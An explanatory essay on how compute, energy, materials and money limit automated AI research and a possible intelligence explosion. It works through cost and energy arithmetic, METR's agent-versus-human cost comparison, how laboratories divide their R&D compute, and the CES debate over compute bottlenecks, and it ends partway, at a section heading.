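# Energy, materials and money as limits on automated research, and who pays for the computing

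## What it means for automated research to hit a limit

In automated research, AI systems propose ideas, run experiments or simulations, and interpret the results with little human help. These systems consist of AI agents, which are programs that run on a language model and can write code, operate a computer and work through a long task step by step. AI companies use these systems to improve AI itself, and scientists use them in fields such as biology and mathematics.

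Automated research uses physical resources. The agents run on computer chips, the chips draw electricity, and research on a new drug or alloy also needs a laboratory. A shortage of chips or power could slow or end an intelligence explosion, the much-discussed forecast of rapid, accelerating progress in AI that comes from AI improving AI. But "not enough chips" might mean that chips are expensive, that factories cannot make them quickly enough, or that physics rules out better ones, and these limits have very different consequences.

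### One turn of the research cycle

Suppose an AI company wants its models to learn the same amount with less computing. An agent reads the code and earlier results and proposes a change, perhaps a new schedule for the size of the adjustments a model makes as it trains. To test this idea, the agent writes the code, trains two small models on the same text, one with each schedule, and compares how well they predict text that was not in their training data. A small difference may be luck, so the agent may have to repeat both runs several times. If the change still helps, the agent next proposes trying it on a larger model, because gains in small models sometimes disappear in larger ones. If it doesn't help, the agent drops it and proposes something else.

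Training runs usually take up most of a research cycle, so a faster agent alone shortens the cycle only slightly. If the agent's own work takes one hour and the runs take nine, an agent that works ten times as fast cuts the cycle from ten hours to 9.1. Cycle time alone does not determine the pace of research, however, because a company with spare chips can run many cycles at once, and a better agent may choose experiments that need shorter runs.

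Agents can now do much of this work, but unevenly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, that length doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answers. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

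Figures from inside the companies are lower than METR's chart would suggest. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI figures from November showing that agents finished only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with the companies' own data. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap is probably because ordinary work, unlike tidy test problems, comes with missing context and no answer key. People at OpenAI still set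 the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, so the research cycle there is only partly automatic.

### Three uses of computing power

Researchers call computing power *compute*, and the cycle above can use three kinds. The two small models use experiment compute, which goes into trial runs that test a research idea. The agent uses inference compute, which is the compute needed to run a trained model. If the new schedule works and the company adopts it for its next product, that product's training run uses training compute.

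The same chips can often do all of these jobs, so a company that gives more of them to experiments has fewer left for customers or for its next big model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still models training, experiment and inference compute as separate inputs, because too little training compute directly holds back the next model, while too little experiment or inference compute holds back the discovery of better methods.

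Better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year.

Engineers count compute in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have decimal points. FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second measures how fast a chip does it. Electricity has a similar pair of units. A watt is a rate of energy use, equal to one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is the amount of energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Engineers therefore measure the size of power stations and data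 centres in watts, while customers pay for electricity by the kilowatt-hour.

A rough calculation shows how these units relate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, supposes that the first AI to match top human experts might take 10²⁹ FLOP to train. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws 1,000 watts would need more than three million years. A million such chips would need a little over three years, drawing a gigawatt (a billion watts, about the output of a large power station) throughout and using roughly 28 billion kilowatt-hours in total. Ten million chips would use the same total energy and finish in under four months, but they would draw ten gigawatts.

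The exact figures matter less than the pattern, because real chips sit idle for part of a run and newer ones do more work per watt. A job of a given size needs about the same total energy however long it takes, but it finishes sooner if more chips and power stations are available at once.

### Good's idea and the three feedback loops

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

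Good's "unquestionably" is too strong because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, and some necessary input may run short. They reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, which is stricter than the usual meaning. Good's argument is about design, but a design has no effect until somebody trains the model or builds the chip. How much training or building an improvement requires depends on which part of the system the AI is improving.

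Forethought separates three feedback loops on this basis. In the software loop, AI improves training algorithms, data and other methods used to make and run models. If this loop alone drives an intelligence explosion, the result is called a software intelligence explosion. The loop needs no new hardware, but it uses existing chips and electricity for experiments, for retraining and for running the agents themselves. Forethought estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months, which is the loop's main delay. Smaller adjustments to a finished model take much less time.

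In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. This produces better chips from the same number of factories. The physical demands are greater here because engineers have to test new processes on real equipment, refit the factories (known as fabs) and then produce enough of the new chips to matter, which takes many months.

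The chip production loop makes more chips, while the chip technology loop makes better ones. In the production loop, robots would build and run new fabs and mine and transport the raw materials. This loop therefore needs robots, minerals, construction and energy on an industrial scale, and each new fab takes years to build.

Forethought expects AI to automate software first, chip technology next and chip production last. AI companies already have data on how their own researchers work, whereas chip engineers often pass their skills from master to apprentice, and robotics has advanced slowly. If that order is right, an intelligence explosion would begin with software, which needs the least new equipment, and face heavier physical demands later, as the quick software gains ran out. Construction delays could also shrink, since AI might find faster ways to build a chip factory. Even with plentiful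 inputs, progress may not accelerate if each round of improvement contributes too little to the next.

### Costs, supply limits and physical ceilings

A high cost doesn't stop automated research if someone chooses to pay it. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Over 250 working days, that would come to almost $6 million for one person, far more than most researchers earn. The work can continue as long as the employer expects the results to be worth more than that. If investors lose patience or the results disappoint, the spending can end within weeks, even with plenty of chips and electricity still available.

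A supply limit restricts how fast an input can grow. If every AI company offered twice as much for chips tomorrow, the price would rise, but existing fabs could make only slightly more chips this year. The extra money would pay for new fabs, which would open years later. A supply limit often looks like a cost to a single buyer, because one company with enough money can outbid its rivals and get all the chips it wants. All the companies together cannot do this, so it is easy to overestimate what the whole industry can get by looking at what one rich laboratory can afford.

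A physical limit caps how far something can grow, no matter how much anyone spends. Ordinary computer chips erase information as they work, and a result in physics called Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit. A fixed supply of energy therefore limits how much computing these chips can do. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a millionfold before reaching Landauer's limit. Reversible computing, a design that avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond it.

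It is tempting to treat a distant ceiling as evidence that progress will be fast. The inference fails, and a standard model of growth toward a maximum makes the reason plain. Let *x* be the amount of computing available now, *K* the ceiling, and *r* the rate at which industry could expand if there were no ceiling. The growth rate is then

*g* = *r* (1 − *x*/*K*).

If *x* is a millionth of the ceiling *K*, the ceiling slows growth by one part in a million. Growth then depends almost entirely on *r*, which is set by supply limits and by what people are willing to spend. Because *x* is about twenty doublings below *K*, an industry that doubles its computing every year would take about twenty years to approach the ceiling, and one that doubles every three months would take about five. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold would add about ten doublings but change this year's growth by too little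 to measure.

The model is too simple in one respect, because progress may get harder well before it reaches the maximum. Forethought expects research on chips to yield less as chips near their physical limits. Higher ceilings can also raise an explosion's top speed by giving it longer to accelerate. Neither effect helps predict the initial pace. One scenario Forethought finds plausible has very high ceilings and a slow start. In it, all three loops are needed, and delays in building things hold progress to about its 2020–2024 pace before it later becomes extremely fast.

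The best direct evidence on near-term speed comes from a METR team that spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

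METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A bottleneck is an input whose scarcity holds back output however plentiful the other inputs are. The finding concerns supply at one well-funded company, so it doesn't show whether the whole industry could speed up together. Outsiders also have little means of checking it because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative.

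## What automated research costs in money and energy

The cost of a research result includes the failed attempts that came before it. Take the agent that tests new training schedules. Each attempt uses inference compute to run the agent, experiment compute for the trial runs, and some of a person's time to check the outcome. If these cost *m*, *e* and *h*, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, the average cost of one success is

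*C* = (*m* + *e* + *h*) / *p*.

Suppose that each attempt costs $50 for the agent, $300 for trial runs and $150 for an hour of checking, or $500 in total. If one attempt in ten works, each successful result costs $5,000. Halving the price of the agent would save $250 per result, while doubling its success rate would save $2,500, so a laboratory should be willing to pay more for an agent that picks better ideas.

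The formula leaves out the work of setting up a project, which can cost more than everything else. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) ran agents on a single small computer that drew tens of watts. Each solved task used a few tens of kilojoules, about a hundredth of a kilowatt-hour, which costs roughly a tenth of a cent. Labour was the largest cost. Before the first usable result on each new type of task, someone had to write and calibrate an independent checking script and stop each run from reading another run's answers. A laboratory can spread this cost over thousands of tasks of the same type, but has to pay it again each time it moves to a new type.

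### Agents against people on the same problem

In July, METR (2026) estimated the cost of using agents and people to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Every entry runs on eight Nvidia H100s, graphics processing units (GPUs) that AI companies use for training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

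METR first estimated what this progress cost in human labour. It interviewed two of the most successful contestants and asked a language model to estimate, from the code and discussions, how many hours each record took. It estimated about 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. The two contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, so METR left that cost out.

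It then gave six AI models the same problem, starting from a record set in March 2026. Each agent could use 32 H100s at once and spend up to $10,000 over five days. In most runs, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost, and running the agent made up the rest.

METR summarises the comparison in a number it calls the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Let *A*(*x*) be the percentage improvement an agent achieves with *x* dollars. People achieve *x*/2,500 per cent for the same money, so the horizon is the budget *x*\* at which

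*A*(*x*\*) = *x*\*/2,500.

The agent gives better value than the person up to the horizon, where it saves nothing, and the person gives better value beyond that. The saving is largest if a manager stops the agent earlier, at the point where its next 1% would cost more than $2,500.

The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the runs. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. If Opus 4.8 used its full $10,000, each 1% cost about $6,700, well over twice the human price. The contest's maintainer judged that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up was worth adopting, because some of the changes were too closely fitted to the contest's exact target. That raises the cost to about $11,000 for each useful 1%.

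Running the agent for longer does not fix this. The agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, and GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants this way. Once the easy adjustments were gone, each additional dollar bought less improvement. In the formula above, *p* falls as the agent uses up the kinds of idea it is good at finding. Human contestants kept finding improvements at a fairly steady price.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% improvement costs people. If the true cost is $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops to $120, and if it is $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its set-up was wasteful, because constant access to 32 chips encouraged the agents to run too many experiments, though it doubts that a less wasteful one would raise the horizons much. Newer models have since replaced all six that were tested. The test also covered agents working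 alone, whereas most researchers work alongside them.

Checking took unusually little computing here. METR reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times, but 40 runs of about 85 seconds on eight chips take less than eight GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). According to METR, confirming that a new method works in the largest models can take millions of dollars of computing. An agent that produces many plausible but wrong ideas would be far more expensive at that scale.

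### What other projects have cost

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes a longer project in which one agent worked on neural network design for about ten weeks. Training runs and waiting for free chips took roughly 90% of that time. The project used about 2,400 GPU-hours and tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A person also spent one or two hours a day watching for failures while the agent was active.

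The paper gives no total in dollars, but we can estimate one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that renting a GPU of this class costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which puts the chips at $3,600 to $7,200. At $10 per million tokens, 30 million tokens for the agent would add $300. An hour or two of supervision each weekday comes to 50 to 100 hours, or $7,500 to $15,000 at METR's wage of $150 an hour. On these assumptions, supervision cost more than the chips and the agent together, even though the agent did the research. The paper does not claim that the project was cheaper than hiring a researcher.

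Running many agents at once makes the model itself expensive. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes the software developer Peter Steinberger's bill for 100 coding agents, about $13,000 per agent for the month. An optimised version would have cost about $3,000 per agent, so the cost of the same number of agents can vary roughly fourfold depending on how someone runs them.

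OpenAI reported in September that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day by mid-August, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a researcher costs $1,200 for an eight-hour day, so the median researcher's agents cost about half as much as the researcher, and the heaviest users' agents cost almost six times as much. OpenAI valued this usage at API prices, the rates that outside developers pay per token, so its own costs may be lower.

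Despite the spending, automated research still needs people. OpenAI's agents now work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation, yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Safety monitoring also takes about 20% as much inference compute as the work being monitored, according to an OpenAI estimate reported by the newsletter The Rundown AI.

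### A thousand chips for ten days

Electricity has barely appeared in these bills, and a larger example shows why. A laboratory that runs 1,000 H100s continuously for ten days uses 240,000 GPU-hours.

An H100 draws about 600 watts under heavy load, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026). A data centre also has to power other server parts, the network and the cooling. GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centres, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Dividing 600 by 0.4 gives 1,500 watts for each chip in use. Electricity prices vary widely by place and contract, so the calculation assumes a round 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rental price range comes from Denain and Wu.

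| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 1,000 chips × 240 hours | 240,000 GPU-hours |
| Power | 1,000 chips × 1.5 kilowatts | 1,500 kilowatts |
| Energy | 1,500 kilowatts × 240 hours | 360,000 kilowatt-hours |
| Electricity bill | 360,000 × $0.10 | $36,000 |
| Rental bill | 240,000 × $1.50 to $3.00 | $360,000 to $720,000 |
| Electricity as a share of rent | $36,000 ÷ rental bill | 5% to 10% |

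The rent normally includes electricity, so the laboratory would not pay for it separately. Most of the rest covers the chips, the building and the owner's profit.

Other estimates are similar. Morrison and colleagues multiply GPU power by 1.74 to account for other computing equipment, and again by 1.2 for cooling and other building loads. Their method gives about 300,000 kilowatt-hours, a sixth less than the table's figure. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that AI computing in the United States cost $219 billion in 2025 and equalled the output of 10.7 million H100s. If those chips ran all year, the price was about $2.30 per chip per hour, near the middle of Denain and Wu's range for rent. If chips were in short supply, rent would be higher and electricity would be an even smaller share of the cost.

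If the price of electricity doubled and the owner of the chips passed on the whole increase, the laboratory's rent for them would rise by only 5–10%. Expensive electricity therefore does little to limit research. A shortage of electricity could limit it more, because chips can't run without power.

The laboratory cannot be sure how much computing it will get for its money. Denain and Wu convert between FLOP and dollars with the formula

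cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Peak speed is measured in FLOP per second, 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilisation for ordinary training. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the ten-day job performs about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at 25% utilisation. At 15%, it performs about 60% as much for the same rent. Utilisation in research tends to be at the low end of the range because chips sit idle between trial runs and some jobs crash. Better scheduling could therefore save a laboratory far more than cheaper electricity would.

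### Cheaper tasks and bigger bills

The cost of a given task is falling quickly. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* announced a model, Terra, that matches the earlier GPT-5.5 on intelligence tests at half the price. Energy use per task has fallen even faster. The International Energy Agency found in 2026 that it had dropped at least tenfold a year in recent years. Only a small part of this can come from better chips, since Epoch AI puts the gain in their energy efficiency at roughly 40% a year. In a tenfold drop, that leaves a factor of about seven for other improvements, such as smaller models and better software.

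But the tasks are also getting larger. The IEA finds that agents, video generation and step-by-step reasoning can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. Even a small shift towards such tasks can cancel a large gain in efficiency. Imagine a service that answers only simple queries, each using 10 units of energy. A year later a simple query uses 1 unit, but 1% of requests go to agents and use 1,000 units each. The average request then uses 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 units, slightly more than before the tenfold improvement. The shift has gone much further inside OpenAI, which says that Codex, its agent for coding and other computer work, produces 99.8% of the output tokens its staff generate in a week.

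An individual agent task still uses little energy. Epoch AI estimates that a chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds, which is less than 3 watt-hours for a 1,000-watt oven. An agent task equivalent to a thousand queries would use less than 3 kilowatt-hours, or 30 cents' worth of electricity. The total becomes large because companies run so many tasks, and because agents start experiments that need far more energy than the agents do.

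Economists call it a rebound effect when greater efficiency makes something cheaper and people respond by using more of it, which cancels some of the saving. In the extreme case, demand grows so much that total resource use rises. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal in this way. The same could happen in automated research. If the cost of testing an idea falls tenfold, a laboratory may test ideas that were previously not worth the money, and its total bill will rise if it tests more than ten times as many ideas as before.

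Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by about 144% a year in 2024 and 2025. Physical computing capacity grew faster than spending, by about 213% a year, because the price of each unit of computing fell by roughly a fifth a year. Their quality-adjusted measure of output grew by more than 2,000% a year.

Korinek and McKelvey reached the last figure by combining estimates for inference and training. For inference, they tracked the lowest price of a model at each level of test performance. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, but answers also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so the effective price per answer fell by 94%, or roughly sixteenfold. Spending that rises 2.4-fold while prices fall sixteenfold buys about 39 times as much output. For training, they assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by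 about two-thirds a year.

AI did not necessarily become twenty times as useful each year. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that test scores may be a poor guide to economic value, and a laboratory gains little from a sixteenfold fall in the price of answers it could already afford. The rebound effect also does not explain all the growth in spending. Agents can now do work that earlier models could not do at any price, and investors have put large sums into the industry. Still, efficiency gains alone have not reduced total spending so far.

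Research use at OpenAI has grown faster than any of these measures. The value of its researchers' agent use, at API prices, has been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, October 2026). This growth cannot last long, because twelve more doublings would take the median researcher's daily use from August's $600 to about $2.5 million.

Some of the growth requires no additional hardware, because the same hardware now supports more agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports a 4.6-fold increase in the capacity to run agents over a year in which computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could support almost 1.8 times as much agent work. Monthly doubling of agent work would use up that gain in less than a month.

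### How laboratories divide their compute

Experiments and other research cost far more than the final training run, which produces the model that a company releases and is the focus of much discussion of AI costs. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final runs. The other 90% went to experiments at various sizes, basic research, the production of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

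To check whether OpenAI was unusual, Denain and Wu looked at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had published their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. They estimated how much computing went into each company's released models, converted it to dollars with the formula above, and compared the result with the company's published research spending.

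Morrison and colleagues had access to the records of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, so they could measure development's share of the computing directly. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the GPU-hours.

| Developer | R&D compute | Share used for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
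| Allen Institute for AI, Olmo 3 | 8.3 million GPU-hours | 17.8% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The agreement is fairly convincing, since the Olmo figure comes from measured chip use and the others from financial estimates. The individual percentages are less certain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs went on one video model, whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share would probably be larger if measured in FLOP rather than money.

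Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

The Olmo records also show which stages of training need the most trial and error. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from a huge body of text. Development used 68.5% of the compute at this stage, a relatively low share because the final runs were so large. In the later stages, which refine the model's knowledge and behaviour, development used more than 90%, because the final runs were small and the researchers tried many versions first. On an earlier project with fewer stages, the development share was only about 50%.

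The Olmo 3 project used about 12.3 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 34 times as much as the ten-day example. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost $1.2 million. Renting the 8.3 million GPU-hours at Denain and Wu's prices would have cost between $12 million and $25 million. That excludes the artificial training data, which a separate supercomputer produced. The final runs accounted for only about a fifth of the computing.

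Some of the energy went to reinforcement learning, a process that resembles automated research. The larger Olmo 3 model learned to reason by attempting many problems and adjusting according to which answers were correct. Refining this reasoning version took 17 times as much energy as refining the version that just follows instructions. Writing out the attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, accounted for 87% of the energy. The chips that adjusted the model sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for the next batch of attempts. Training models to act as agents will probably use even more energy, because a single attempt can involve a long series of actions.

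Agents could also change how laboratories divide their compute, but it is unclear in which direction. Good agents might reduce the number of experiments by discarding weak ideas before testing them, but if agents are cheap to run, they might propose so many ideas that the number rises. Morrison and colleagues expect automated research to add to the cost of development. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing available, so the agents may not be the reason.

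### The cost of not selling compute

A company that uses its chips for research instead of for customers gives up income. This lost income is an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. It can be much larger than the company's bills for the research, even though it doesn't appear on any invoice.

In the ten-day example, the true cost depends on what the thousand chips would otherwise have done. If the laboratory owns them and they would have sat idle, the experiment costs at most $36,000 in electricity. If the laboratory could have rented them to another company, it gives up $360,000 to $720,000. If it is turning away customers during a shortage, and they would have paid $5 for each hour of a chip's work, it loses $1.2 million in sales.

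OpenAI's figure of $600 a day uses API prices, which reflect the company's real cost only if it could have sold the same tokens to someone else. That is a fair assumption when customers are using all the available chips, but the figure overstates the cost when demand is low.

Chips can also move between research projects. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, because of concerns about the model's hacking abilities. Over the following week, OpenAI gave 59.2% less GPU capacity to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models and 17.2% more to reinforcement learning on other models. The increase made up for about 85% of the reduction, so the total capacity for reinforcement learning hardly changed. When OpenAI used those chips for Astra experiments, it gave up experiments it could have run on other models.

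## Whether scarce computing power caps the speed of AI research

A laboratory can move chips between projects, but it can't add many to its total within a few months. It can add automated researchers much faster, because it can start another copy of an agent in seconds and each improvement in software lets the same chips run more copies. In a software intelligence explosion, the amount of thinking that goes into AI research might grow a thousandfold while the compute for experiments stayed the same.

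Some sceptics expect this imbalance to stop the explosion early. Their argument, the compute bottleneck objection, has five steps:

1. AI research needs experiments, because nobody can reliably tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a model will work.
2. Experiments need compute.
3. The supply of compute is nearly fixed over the months that an explosion would last.
4. Thinking can replace experiments only up to a point. Better planning saves some compute, but once every experiment is well planned, more thought saves nothing.
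5. Past that point, additional AI researchers stop speeding up progress, however many there are.

Progress at that top speed wouldn't last either, because ideas get harder to find and each new one takes more experiments than the last.

Few people dispute that experiments matter, and the claim that computing power is in limited supply holds up fairly well. Final training runs use little of the research compute. Cancelling all of OpenAI's in 2024 would have given its other research only about 11% more. Diverting chips that serve customers would free up more, but it would be expensive, and the company could do it only once. The main disagreement is over how far thinking can replace experiments, and whether experiments must keep using as much computing power as they do now.

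### A formula for the maximum speed

Economists have a standard formula for two inputs that can partly replace each other, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). It can take this form:

*Y*^ρ = *αK*^ρ + (1 − *α*)*L*^ρ

Here *Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is cognitive labour, which is all the thinking done by human and AI researchers. All three equal 1 today. The weight *α*, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute relative to labour. The parameter *ρ*, which can't exceed 1, measures how easily one input can replace the other.

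If ρ is negative, the inputs are complements and progress has a ceiling. To find it, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. A very large number raised to a negative power is almost zero, so the labour term disappears and leaves *Y*^ρ = *α*. The maximum speed is therefore

*Y*max = *α*^(1/ρ).

With equal weights (*α* = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5 to the power of −5, or 32, so even unlimited AI researchers would make progress at most 32 times as fast as today.

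Many economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), a negative ρ corresponds to a σ below one. The table gives the speeds for several values as multiples of today's pace, assuming equal weights.

| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
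| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 32 | no ceiling |

Davidson puts economists' estimates of ρ for other industries between −1.2 and −0.15. One study of American manufacturing found a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about six. Epoch AI had argued that a value like this would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency improved tenfold.

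The ceilings depend heavily on the assumption of equal weights. When a company spends its money efficiently, the weight on compute should match compute's share of its research budget. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. Raising *α* from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5.7 to 2.8 for ρ = −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 for ρ = −0.2.

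Unlimited labour is also a mathematical limit that no laboratory would reach. AI researchers run on chips too, so if hardware is fixed, their number can grow only as software improvements reduce the computing power each one needs. The column for 1,000 times the labour is the better guide to an explosion's early stages, and the choice of ρ makes much less difference there.

### Whether today is a fair starting point

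A critic of Davidson's essay objected that these ceilings assume today's mix of labour and compute is balanced. The same ρ gives very different ceilings depending on which mix an economist treats as balanced. Imagine a company with the same chips as today's laboratories but a thousandth of their researchers. An economist there who set the company's own inputs to 1, with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, would calculate the usual ceiling of 5.7 times the company's current pace. But under the formula we calibrated for today's laboratories, the company works at about 1/206 of their pace, and unlimited labour would raise it to 5.7 times their pace, a speedup of almost 1,200 times.

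A starting point with compute and labour in balance looks like a coincidence, because the compute behind language models has grown by about seven orders of magnitude in a decade, far more than the number of people working on them. If the two inputs were strong complements, labour should by now be so scarce that extra chips would be nearly worthless, but companies keep buying them.

The formula has a partial defence. Laboratories pay top researchers very high salaries, and those researchers keep asking for more compute, so more of either input still seems to be useful today. That is evidence that the two inputs are roughly in balance, but it doesn't explain how they stayed in balance while growing at such different rates. One possible explanation is that raw compute is the wrong input to count, because experiments have become larger.

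### Davidson's case for a higher ceiling

Davidson accepts that compute might eventually cap an explosion, but thinks estimates from other industries put the cap much too low. Those estimates usually come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two. Applying them to a thousandfold increase in labour extends the formula far beyond the range where anyone has tested it.

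Most of the estimates also cover short periods. Over longer periods, ρ tends to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because companies gradually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. A factory might take decades to do this. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their own work in days or weeks, although they would have to test the new methods, which could also require experiments.

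Another problem is that the industrial data are about hiring more workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would also make them smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers compared a laboratory whose staff all matched its median employee with one whose staff all matched its best. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, replacing good human researchers with excellent ones would already speed up progress by more than the 5.7-fold ceiling allows for any amount of intelligence.

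Davidson also considers what an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers could do with today's chips. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and optimise every piece of code. He finds a ceiling below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, which rules out most of the values from other industries. This judgement draws on conversations with researchers, and a sceptic could reject it without contradicting any data.

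In the CES formula, the scarcer input limits output. But Davidson points out that AI research has several routes to better models, such as extrapolating from small trials, improving the software around a finished model, or having models generate their own training data. A compute shortage would cap the speed of research only if it blocked all of them, because a laboratory can take whichever route needs the least compute.

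Based on these arguments, he expects a ρ between −0.2 and 0 and concludes that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. For this estimate, he defines an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, with no new hardware. This standard is very demanding, because a gain of that size normally takes more than ten years if algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

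Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives a probability of about 60%, but for a less demanding outcome, that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. The two percentages are compatible, and neither is a revision of the other.

### Cheaper experiments and near-frontier experiments

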